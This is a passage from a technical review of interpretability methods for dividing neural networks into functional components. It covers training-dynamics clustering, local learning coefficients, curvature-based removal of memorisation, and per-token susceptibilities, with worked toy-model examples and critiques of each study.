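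These tests show that the second model uses its own parts, but not that the transformer contains the same parts, because the researchers made the deletions only in the second model. The order in which the units formed fits the theory, with a rank correlation of −0.74 to −0.78 between learning time and demand divided by complexity, depending on the cut-off for adding units. However, all of these figures come from a single training run, and the researchers estimated complexity roughly, from how many groups of MLP weights changed.

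In a separate experiment, Minniti and colleagues wrote the naming procedure as a program and trained a larger transformer to match its intermediate steps. Accuracy rose from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent. This supports using such steps as training targets, but they came from the program and were not found in a network.

### Directions that spread across every head

The methods so far are meant to find sets of parameters, or directions that represent them. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, questions whether the strongest patterns in training correspond to such sets. Xu trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and found the few directions that accounted for most of the movement in each window of 20 consecutive updates to the attention weights.

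These directions separated clearly from the rest in all 12 runs where the network grokked (generalised long after fitting its training data), and in only one of 24 control runs. But they weren't concentrated in particular heads. The largest share of a direction in any one of the eight heads was about 0.14, close to the 0.125 that an even spread would give. Moving the weights along a direction changed the activations in about 40 of 128 possible dimensions. The directions also shared no more sparse autoencoder features than random directions did.

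Xu found more structure by asking which inputs each direction affected. If h(a, b) is the residual stream for the inputs a and b, and v is one of the directions, the effect is

f(a, b) = |h(a, b) after a small step along v − h(a, b)|².

For addition, Xu averaged f over all inputs with the same sum and split the result into waves. In each of the top three directions, the strongest wave had a frequency of 25 or 26 and held up to 40 per cent of the signal's power, compared with the 2 per cent expected if the power were spread evenly across frequencies. For multiplication, a single frequency stood out only after Xu replaced the numbers with their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Xu calls these patterns functional modes because they describe what changes in the network's function rather than where the change happens.

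The evidence is uneven. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more wave-like than the weaker ones. For x² + y², Xu's best description explained only 16 per cent of the changes in activations. Researchers studying language would also have to find suitable coordinates without an algebraic formula to work from.

Xu's results are strong evidence against the idea that each function has its own head, but weaker evidence against parameter groups in general, because a functional component can include a few parameters from every head. The method also requires the leading directions to be orthogonal, so if two components change in the same window, each direction may mix them. The diffuse directions would then reflect how Xu divided up the updates, and not necessarily how the components are laid out.

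### Clustering the weights themselves

The simplest approach would be to record every weight throughout training and group those that rise and fall together. Little published work seems to do this to find functional components. The closest example, *Enhancing Neural Training via a Correlated Dynamics Model* (Brokman, Betser and Turjeman, 2023), is instead about describing training compactly and reducing the computation it requires.

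Their method, correlation mode decomposition, takes a sample of weights and clusters them by the absolute correlation between their trajectories. It picks one reference weight for each cluster, or mode, and assigns every other weight in the network to the reference it correlates with most. Each weight's history then becomes a stretched and shifted copy of its reference:

wᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢ w_ref(t) + bᵢ

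Ten or fewer modes were usually enough, even for image classifiers with millions of weights. Weights from the same layer were typically spread across several modes. Replacing the weights of the classifier ResNet18 with their modelled values raised its accuracy from 90.9 to 92.4 per cent.

That improvement doesn't show that the modes are functional. Brokman and colleagues attribute it to smoother trajectories, and two standard methods that average weights over time, without grouping them, reached 92.2 and 92.3 per cent. Ten modes are also far too few to separate a large network's many abilities. Any two weights that drift steadily in one direction will correlate strongly, whatever their functions. Removing one mode's changes and measuring which predictions get worse would directly test whether that mode is functional.

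### Why learning together doesn't mean working together

If the two types of example in the four-weight model are equally common, both products reach one half at t = 4.6, and all four weights follow exactly the same curve. Clustering the weights by trajectory therefore merges the two pairs, although ablation still separates them.

POLCA can fail here too. The curvature is now the same for both pairs, so a direction that raises all four weights is as valid as one that raises only a and b. Along that shared direction, both types of example improve together. Curves of the refined local learning coefficient, a curvature measure for individual components, would also coincide unless the researcher computed them separately for each type of example. Per-example gradients from a single checkpoint still separate the pairs.

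The optimiser can also link the learning of unrelated abilities. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a small network learned two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The researchers trained it with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Performance on the rarer task began to improve quickly only after the network had learned the more common one. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long.

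Liu and colleagues explain this with an extreme version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. While the common task's gradients are much larger, they determine nearly all of the signs, so the rare task barely affects the parameter updates. Once the common task's gradients shrink, the rare task's gradients determine most of the signs. An observer might conclude that the second ability depends on the first, when the two tasks only compete for the same updates. The result also limits where the law of demand and complexity applies, because that law assumes plain gradient descent.

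Weights can also grow together because of the architecture. De Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, show mathematically that weights in adjacent layers reinforce each other's growth when they share a neuron, as a and b do. In simple fully connected networks that start from small random weights, this feedback produces channels of strongly connected neurons from input to output. They found these channels on four quite different datasets. The channels may still contribute to performance, since networks that trained poorly lacked them. But a correlated group of weights could reflect this general tendency rather than a particular ability.

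Parts of a network that work together can also develop at very different times. In one composite task that Minniti and colleagues studied, the answer combined two parities, one unique to the task and one shared with other tasks. The network learned the unique parity by step 750 and the shared one only at step 12,550. Grouping by timing would separate them, although the correct answer requires both.

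Training again with a different mix of data can expose some of these accidents. In the four-weight model, making one type of example more common causes the two pairs to rise at different times, but a still rises with b, and c with d.

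## Grouping by the curvature and flatness of the loss

In the trained four-weight model, the loss doesn't change if a rises and b falls so that their product stays at 1. a and c have no such trade-off. The flat directions of the loss around the final weights therefore show which weights work together, even if both pairs formed at the same time.

Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and their colleagues, many of them at the research organisation Timaeus, have built a research programme on this kind of flatness. They think structure in the data shapes the geometry of the loss, and that this geometry indicates the network's internal structure. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) try to match patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss, the order in which a network learns, and the computations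 it ends up with to one another. They hope that measuring the geometry may eventually replace the slow work of analysing attention heads one at a time.

### Flatness as a volume

The programme takes its mathematics from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Suppose that w* is a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

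V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. When m is 1, each halving of ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, because the weights can still move in many ways without raising the loss.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that a direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to the local learning coefficient (LLC), and a completely flat direction adds nothing. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼. The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ therefore has an LLC of 1 at its minimum, although the Hessian there is nonzero only in the w₁ direction.

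In the four-weight model, the Hessian for the weights a and b at a = b = 1 is

p × [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

where p is the frequency of type A examples. Its eigenvalues are 2p, for raising both weights together, and 0, for raising one and lowering the other. The data constrain only one direction, so the pair has an LLC of ½. The table gives the values when some weights can move and the rest stay fixed.

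| Weights that can move | Region of low loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| a | a short interval around 1 | ½ |
| c | a short interval around 1 | ½ |
| a and b | a thin strip along the curve ab = 1 | ½ |
| a and c | a small ellipse | 1 |
| all four | a thin layer around the settings where ab = 1 and cd = 1 | 1 |

The separate coefficients of a and b add up to 1, but their joint coefficient is ½ because the data determine only their product. For a and c, the joint coefficient equals the sum of the separate ones. A joint coefficient below the sum therefore means the two weights share a constraint, and checking every pair of weights recovers the two components from the final weights alone.

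In larger networks, some shared constraints come from the architecture. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights never changes the network's output, whatever the neuron has learned. The joint coefficient of those weights would therefore probably be lower than the sum of their separate coefficients in any ReLU network. The test would then group each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together, but it might reveal little about which neurons belong together.

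### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) explains that finding an exact coefficient generally requires a separate mathematical analysis for each kind of model. Researchers therefore estimate it by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. Starting from a checkpoint w*, the sampler repeatedly takes a small step down the gradient, moves slightly back towards w* and adds random noise. Over many steps, it visits parameter settings with a probability roughly proportional to

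exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · |w − w*|²)

Here n is the number of examples and β is the inverse temperature. Their product, nβ, controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, while γ controls how tightly it stays near the checkpoint. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over the samples − loss at w*).

Where the loss is mostly flat, the noise can move the weights without raising the loss much, which keeps the estimate low.

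The calculation has an exact answer when only one weight in the four-weight model can move:

λ̂ = ½ × nβp / (nβp + γ)

where p is now the frequency of the type of example that uses the weight. If nβ = 10 and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.45 for a and 0.25 for c, although both true values are ½. The true coefficient doesn't depend on how steep a constrained direction is, but the estimate does, and here the steepness reflects how common each type of example is. Raising nβ brings both estimates closer to ½. In a real network, it also requires smaller steps and longer sampling.

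### Five stages in a small language model

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect the LLC to change in steps during learning. The theory describes Bayesian learners, which assign a probability to every parameter setting and update it as data arrive. With n examples, such a learner favours the region of parameter space with the lowest value of roughly

n × loss + λ × log n.

Suppose a simple solution has an average loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10, while a complex solution has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 20. The learner favors the simple solution up to about 9,100 examples and the complex one after that. If two solutions have the same loss, it favors the one with the lower LLC, which *Patterning* (2026) treats as simpler.

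Gradient descent isn't a Bayesian learner. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it an open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls its link to stages in ordinary training conjectural. Hoogland and colleagues used the theory as an analogy and tested whether the LLC was informative in practice.

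They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They estimated the LLC of the whole model at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model within each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns to predict the next token from the current one |
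| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use their positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No major change |

Four more runs with different random seeds also went through stages LM1 to LM4, and LM5 split into further stages in three of the five runs. Unlike the measures that Nanda and colleagues used for the addition circuit, the procedure doesn't require knowing the mechanism beforehand.

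However, the researchers chose what to measure after drawing the boundaries, and a wide enough search might find some change in almost any stretch of training. The boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing, and they don't show when a circuit begins to form. The heads that later made up the induction circuit started to read from one another in LM2, before there was any sign of the circuit in their attention patterns or the model's outputs.

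The LLC fell during LM3, which the theory doesn't readily explain, since its standard examples involve a learner moving to more complex solutions. Hoogland and colleagues partly explained a similar fall in another small transformer, which learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Late in training, many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, so its answer depended on only a few dimensions of the residual stream. Changes to many other weights then no longer affected the output. The LLC can fall in this way while the network continues to improve on typical inputs, so a lower LLC doesn't mean the network has lost an ability.

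### A coefficient for each attention head

A single LLC for the whole model can show when a change happened, but not where in the network. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced the refined LLC. To measure one component, they freeze all the other weights and let the sampler move only that component. To measure its role in one kind of data, they also calculate the loss on that data alone. In the four-weight model, for example, the weight *a* has a refined LLC of ½ on the full data but 0 on type B examples, because it doesn't affect the loss on them.

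They applied the method to all 16 heads of a two-layer model like the one with the five stages. They also sorted the heads by function, using attention patterns and ablations:

- two previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one;
- one current-token head, which attends almost entirely to the current token;
- two induction heads;
- eleven multigram heads, which help to predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from".

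The curves of each head's refined LLC over training started out similar and gradually diverged. The researchers grouped them with K-means, an algorithm that puts each curve in the group whose average it most resembles, and the groups matched the types of head. They could not have clustered the heads confidently from their final values alone, so the shapes of the curves added information.

Sixteen heads are a small sample, and one type has only one member. The multigram type also includes every head that didn't fit elsewhere. More fundamentally, the method measures components that the researcher has already chosen. Here those components are whole heads, so the results can't reveal a component that uses a few weights from several heads. Clustering the heads' curves shows only which heads developed alike.

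Second-layer heads with higher final refined LLCs tended to memorise more sequences, while those with lower values followed simple rules, such as induction or closing brackets. This fits the idea that the refined LLC measures how much information it takes to specify what a component does.

At the end of training, the two induction heads, which the paper labels 1:6 and 1:7, had almost identical refined LLCs on general text, but 1:6 had a much higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues concluded that 1:6 had specialised in patterns common in code, and checked this by ablation. The predictions that worsened most without 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without 1:7. The LLC curves for code also suggested that 1:7 formed several thousand steps before 1:6, and ablations at successive checkpoints supported this.

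### A circuit for multigrams

Another change of data led to the discovery of a new circuit. Wang and colleagues generated data with a one-layer transformer, which can learn simple multigrams but can't pass information from one layer of heads to another. The refined LLC on these data therefore measured how much each head stored about simple multigrams.

At first, the values on these data resembled those on ordinary text. From about stage LM3 onwards, they declined relative to the ordinary values in every head. The reason was obvious for heads that became previous-token or induction heads, because their function had changed. But the relative decline was also large in the first-layer multigram heads, even though ablations had shown that these were involved mainly in multigrams throughout training. The researchers suspected that these heads were shifting from simple multigrams to supporting the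 second layer with more complex ones.

They tested this idea on head 1:5, a second-layer head that closes brackets. When they averaged out the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to the input of 1:5, leaving their other effects intact, the loss on nested brackets rose. This effect appeared at about the time the heads' roles seemed to change. For unnested brackets, the effect was small by the end of training. Measurements of how strongly the second-layer multigram heads read from the first-layer ones also rose during LM4.

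Individual sequences also moved between heads. At step 8,500, one first-layer head seemed to predict the last word of phrases like "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head did this instead, and the first-layer head predicted "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago".

These tests give stronger evidence for the multigram circuit than there is for the clusters of curves, because the researchers used the refined LLC to hypothesize a particular connection and then intervened on it. Only the earlier checkpoints show that the first-layer heads used to do a different job.

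### Unfinished checkpoints and unknown true values

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator assumes the checkpoint is a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They also can't check their estimates, because they don't know the true LLC of any transformer they studied. They are more confident about which of two heads has the higher LLC than about the estimated values.

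The behaviour of the estimator on a slope shows why the assumption matters. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculated what happens where the loss has a constant gradient g and no curvature. In the notation used above, the estimate is

λ̂ = −(nβ)² |g|² / γ.

The sampler drifts downhill to losses lower than the checkpoint's, so the supposed count of constrained directions is negative. A larger γ reduces this error by keeping the samples closer to the checkpoint, but it also makes the measurement depend partly on γ.

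Cai examined an alternative that uses the variance of the sampled losses and so doesn't need the loss at the checkpoint. Researchers usually calculate each loss on a small random batch of examples, and differences between batches add to the variance. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, this noise made up about 78 per cent of the measured variance at one checkpoint. After Cai subtracted it, the variance dipped and then rose in all five runs, whereas the uncorrected values had fallen over the same period. Noise can hide a turning point in this measure, which is a concern for any method that uses turning points to mark stages.

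Hoogland and colleagues give two reasons for confidence in the estimator. Earlier tests recovered known coefficients from trained parameters, even when training had not reached an exact minimum, and their own estimates stayed stable during training when γ was large enough. But they can't explain why the estimator should work far from a minimum, and suggest that it may measure the geometry of some function other than the loss.

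### Larger models

Without known coefficients for large transformers, researchers can still check whether the estimates agree with some other measure of complexity. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used compression. Rounding every weight to the nearest point on a grid saves memory, but a grid that is too coarse raises the loss. For a model with d parameters and a grid spacing of h, each grid cell has a volume of about h^d. If a cell has to fit inside the region of low loss, whose volume is about ε^λ, then each parameter needs roughly

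(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits.

A model with a higher LLC should therefore need a finer grid.

The researchers tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At a series of checkpoints, they estimated the LLC of the whole model and found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. The two measures were related almost linearly across much of training (R² of 0.98 for the models they highlight). This is encouraging, but both measures rise during training and so would correlate anyway, and the fits leave out some checkpoints. Because the experiment used only whole-model LLCs, it doesn't test whether refined LLCs can separate components at this size.

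In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled around the weights of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. They used the samples to calculate susceptibilities (responses to small shifts in the data), not LLCs. Their work shows that the sampling is practical for a model of this size, but it doesn't show that heads in large models have the distinctive curves found in the two-layer transformer.

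### Separating memorised from general behaviour

The LLC doesn't measure how steep a constrained direction is, but steepness can also help divide up a network. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used it to separate the parts of weight matrices used to recite memorised data from those that support general abilities. Their method needs a sample of data but only one checkpoint.

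Earlier research had found that the loss on a memorised example is often sharply curved, because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reciting it. Merullo and colleagues argue that the pattern reverses when researchers average the curvature over many examples. Suppose one direction in weight space has a curvature of 100 on one example in a thousand and 0 on the others, while another has a curvature of 1 on every example. Their average curvatures are 0.1 and 1, so directions used for only a few memorised examples look flatter than directions shared by many examples.

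Even one large weight matrix has far too many parameters for its full Hessian to be practical. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Each gradient for a weight matrix W combines an input x and an error signal δ, and K-FAC averages the two separately:

A = average of xxᵀ, G = average of δδᵀ.

The eigenvectors vⱼ of A are directions in the input, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G are directions in the output. Together they divide the matrix into simple pieces:

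W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The estimated curvature of each piece is the eigenvalue for uᵢ multiplied by the eigenvalue for vⱼ. To edit the network, the researchers keep the highest-curvature pieces that together account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. They compute the gradients using targets sampled from the model's own predictions, so estimating the curvature needs no labels.

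The first layer of the four-weight model splits into a piece that handles type A examples, with a curvature of 1.8, a piece that handles type B, with 0.2, and two pieces that never affect the output. Keeping 60 per cent of the total curvature preserves only the type A piece, so the edited model still answers 1 on type A examples but answers 0 on type B. The model learned both types in the same way, but type B is rarer. A piece can therefore have low average curvature because it holds something the network has memorised, or only because few examples use it.

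Merullo and colleagues found that, even before any edits, real networks partly separated memorised passages from other text. In one layer of the language model OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the steepest tenth responded 26 per cent more strongly to the other text.

They then edited the MLPs in three of the model's layers, keeping 60 per cent of the curvature. One test measured how often the model could continue passages from its training data exactly for 48 tokens, and another measured how often it could complete the last eight tokens of famous quotations. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to choose individual weights to switch off, and with singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks directions by their size in the weight matrix and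 uses no data. They measured general damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss.

| Model | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

The K-FAC edit worked much better than BalancedSubnet on quotations, which neither method had used as examples. But SVD did almost as well without measuring curvature, so these scores are only weak evidence that the improvement comes from curvature. The gap between K-FAC and SVD was larger in the 1-billion-parameter version, where K-FAC reduced recitation of quotations to 27.7 per cent and SVD to 39.6 per cent. The researchers also needed examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit.

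An image classifier gave a cleaner test, because the researchers knew what it had memorised. They trained it with random labels on 10 per cent of the images, which it could fit only by memorising them. Both K-FAC and SVD reduced its recall of the memorised labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. After the K-FAC edit, the classifier gave the true label for 66.5 per cent of these images, up from 10.5 per cent, so removing the flat pieces exposed an ability it already had. After the SVD edit, the figure was 58.9 per cent. K-FAC also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent, and SVD raised it to 67.8 per cent.

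In the language model, the K-FAC edit affected some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions that require remembered facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but incorrectly added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Accuracy barely changed on factual questions about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78 per cent on the rarest relations, such as a company's chief executive. The four-weight model suggests this would happen if the edit removes whatever only a few examples use.

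The drops in mathematics performance are harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised sums or uses precise machinery that most text doesn't require. Ablating the flat pieces shows that arithmetic depends on them, but the ablation removes many at once, so it doesn't identify a component for arithmetic or show how one would work.

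## Grouping by how components respond to changes in the data

The comparison of the two induction heads on computer code showed that a head's refined LLC depends on the data as well as on the head. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a general method, which measures how much a component's value would change if the data shifted slightly. This quantity is called a susceptibility, after the physics term for how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. Measuring it requires one checkpoint and some data, but no training history.

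### The response to a small shift

Let w* be the checkpoint, and let φ be the rise in loss when only component C moves away from it:

φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*).

The average of φ over SGLD samples, multiplied by nβ, is the estimate of the refined LLC. Now suppose that a small share h of the data comes from a different source. The loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The susceptibility of C is

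χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0,

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the sampled parameter settings.

Measuring this doesn't require sampling again on the shifted data. The shift multiplies the probability of each parameter setting by exp(−nβhΔL). When h is small and the probabilities again add up to 1, this factor is approximately

1 − nβh(ΔL − ⟨ΔL⟩).

Settings with an above-average ΔL become less likely, and the others become more likely. The average of φ therefore changes by −nβh × Cov(φ, ΔL), which gives

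χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues picture the samples as a cloud of points, with φ on one axis and ΔL on the other. If the two rise together, the shift reduces the weight of points with high φ, so the average of φ falls. If they are uncorrelated, the average doesn't change. One set of samples around one checkpoint is therefore enough to estimate the response to any small shift.

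The formula holds in the four-weight model. When only the weight a moves, with nβ = 10 and γ = 1 as before, the average of φ is 0.045, one tenth of the earlier LLC estimate of 0.45. If a share h of the data switches to type B examples, type A examples become rarer and constrain the weight a less tightly, so the average rises to 0.45/(10 − 9h). Its slope at h = 0 is 0.0405, and dividing by nβ gives a susceptibility of 0.00405. The covariance gives the same number without any change to the data. If a moves by δ, φ is 0.45δ² and ΔL is −0.45δ². The variance of δ² is 0.02, so −Cov(φ, ΔL) = 0.45² × 0.02 = 0.00405.

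### One token at a time

The new data can be as small as a single token y in a context x. With ℓ as the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Averaging these per-token values over a dataset gives the response to a shift towards that dataset. Baker and colleagues checked this on real estimates. They had computed the dataset responses with a 10 per cent mixture, so the averages should have been ten times as large. The fitted slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

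They read a negative value as a sign that the head supports the continuation ("expression"), because changes to the head that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss. They read a positive value as suppression, because changes that make the token more likely tend to raise the overall loss. The value for the same token can have either sign. For one first-layer head, "to" usually had a positive value as an ordinary English word and a negative value as part of a mathematical typesetting command.

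In the four-weight model, the negative values appear where expected. The table gives the susceptibilities in thousandths, with one weight varying at a time.

| Weight | Type A example | Type B example |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | −0.45 | 4.05 |
| c or d | 1.25 | −11.25 |

But the positive values don't indicate suppression. The weight a has no effect on type B examples, and its value there is positive only because the formula subtracts the average loss, which depends on a. Without that subtraction, a's value would be −4.5 on type A and 0 on type B. Baker and colleagues also subtract each head's average before they analyse the values, so a positive value may mean only that a head matters less to this token than to most.

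They looked for independent support by comparing the susceptibilities with each head's direct effect on next-token scores, and found no consistent relationship. The test was crude because it averaged over all the contexts in which a token appeared. The susceptibilities were also almost uncorrelated with the effects of ablating the same heads.

### A table of tokens and heads

To look for structure, the researchers put the per-token values in a table with a row for each token in context and a column for each head. They used the two-layer, attention-only transformer whose heads the earlier studies had already sorted by function, and took 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, such as patents, legal opinions and code. After rescaling every column to have the same variance, they applied principal component analysis, which approximates the table as

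X ≈ t₁v₁ᵀ + t₂v₂ᵀ + t₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a principal component (PC), a statistical pattern rather than a functional component. The list v has one number per head, and t has one per token, so a PC groups heads and tokens jointly. Heads with the same sign in v respond alike, and the tokens with extreme values in t show which data they respond to.

| | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, layer 0 | 95.34% | 1.83% | 0.73% |
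| Variance explained, layer 1 | 99.14% | 0.39% | 0.11% |
| Main contrast between tokens | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | Word endings against repeated sequences | Closing brackets against other tokens |
| Heads that stand out | None | The induction circuit | Heads that close brackets, less clearly |

PC2 separates the induction circuit from the other heads. In the first layer, both previous-token heads and the current-token head have one sign and the other five heads have the opposite sign. In the second layer, the two induction heads have one sign and the six multigram heads have the other. Baker and colleagues found the induction circuit in PC2 in all four models they trained from different random seeds, although different heads make up the circuit in each. Five heads stand out in PC3, and ablation had linked three of them to closing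 brackets.

### What the small percentages mean

In the second layer, the pattern that identifies the induction heads accounts for less than half a per cent of the variance, but this doesn't measure how much induction matters to the model. PC1 is nearly the same for every head, so it can't distinguish them, however much variance it explains. Of the variance left after removing PC1, PC2 accounts for 39 per cent in the first layer and 45 per cent in the second.

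Part of PC1 may come from how susceptibilities are estimated. The estimator varies only one head's weights for the terms that involve φ, but varies all the weights for the average of ΔL. A token whose loss rises sharply when all the weights vary therefore gets a higher value for every head. Such tokens could appear to be suppressed throughout the network even if no head suppresses them. Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets are plausible candidates, because predicting them depends on precise use of the context.

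Patterns this small could also be noise. The loadings barely changed across ten fresh draws of tokens, so the patterns aren't an accident of token choice. They could still come from errors in the SGLD sampling, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand well how the sampler's settings affect the results. The four seeds are better evidence that the patterns are real, since the patterns would be unlikely to identify the right heads each time if they were only sampling noise.

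For a second analysis, the researchers recorded each head's response to whole datasets at 29 training checkpoints and put all the measurements in one table. The first three PCs explained 85.78, 10.76 and 1.63 per cent of the variance. PC2 distinguished the second-layer multigram heads and PC3 the two induction heads, so the main division between heads appeared again, and it accounted for much more of the variance than in the first analysis.

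Like the refined LLC studies, both analyses can only group whole heads.

### The same table during training

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same model but mapped tokens instead of heads. They recorded how the 16 heads respond to tokens in context in a table with 260,000 rows, one per token, and computed it at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. They then plotted each table with UMAP, which places points in two or three dimensions so that near neighbours stay near. Tokens lie close together when the 16 heads respond to them in similar ways.

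At step 900, PC1 explained 98.81 per cent of the variance, and tokens of different types were mixed in one long, thin body. By the end of training, PC1's share had fallen to 95.19 per cent, and the body had bands of word endings, numbers, word starts and repeated sequences. The band of repeated sequences separated from the rest between steps 9,000 and 17,500, mostly during the stage when the induction heads form. Over that period, PC2's share of the variance among these tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. The heads' average responses to these tokens had begun to change at around step 2,000, which fits the earlier finding that the circuit's heads began to read from one another well before this was visible in their attention patterns.

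The maps also showed a group of spaces that the researchers weren't looking for. These spaces, which followed other spaces, had separated from the main body by step 9,000 and later rejoined it as a "fin". Points further out along the fin tended to have more spaces before them. The researchers infer that the model has machinery for counting spaces, possibly distributed over many heads, but they don't know how it would work. A simpler explanation is that a run of spaces becomes easier to continue as it gets longer, so the responses change gradually without any counter. Ablation or patching could help decide between the two.

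The fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, so whatever separates it lies in the fourth or later ones. The fourth explains only 0.33 per cent of the variance. UMAP can create false clusters, so the researchers redrew the maps with widely different settings and discarded any structure that didn't appear in all of them.

The four seeds produced similar maps, each with a fin and the same types of token in the same regions, although the heads responsible for induction differed. In two of the seeds, the spaces formed the fin without first separating from the main body, so the final arrangement was more consistent across seeds than its development. The prominence of the fin probably also depends on the tokenizer, which often treats single spaces as separate tokens.

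### Modes of the data

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to Pythia-14M, a larger model with MLPs, and proposed a reason for tokens to form groups. Imagine a table of the true probability of every next token after every context. Singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, each of which pairs a pattern across contexts with a pattern across next tokens. Their worked example has three contexts that end in a full stop. With equal odds for the third context, the table is:

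| Next token | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| New line | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The first mode weights the three contexts equally and the two continuations equally. The second contrasts a capitalised word with a new line, and context 1 with context 2. Context 3 has no weight in the second mode because both continuations are equally likely after it.

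The list of every component's susceptibility to a token y in context x then breaks down as

χ(x, y) = Σ s_αβ(x, y) · χ_αβ − constant.

The coefficient s_αβ depends only on the data and describes how far context pattern α and next-token pattern β account for y following x. The vector χ_αβ describes how the model's components respond to that pair of patterns. Two tokens should therefore get similar responses if they follow their contexts for similar reasons, or if they differ only in a pair of patterns to which the model doesn't respond.

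Nobody can compute the modes of real text, because the true probabilities are unknown. The decomposition motivates the search for clusters, but the clusters don't directly test it. Tokens that follow the same pattern should have similar susceptibilities, but the converse can fail. Each token in Pythia-14M has only 32 susceptibilities, one per measured component, so two unrelated patterns can produce similar lists.

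### The 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 780,000 token-context pairs, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text. They rescaled each component's values and then subtracted each pair's average across components, which removes the response common to all components. They linked each pair to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance, the share of the members' link strength that goes to pairs outside the group. Filan and colleagues scored a division of neurons into groups by summing the same ratio over the groups.

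The search starts from a random token and takes a random walk along the links, with a small chance at each step of jumping back to the start. It ranks the tokens by how often the walk visits them and cuts the list where conductance is lowest. If the cut keeps nearly every token the walk reached, the walk began in the dense middle of the data, so the search discards those tokens and starts again elsewhere. It also rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens.

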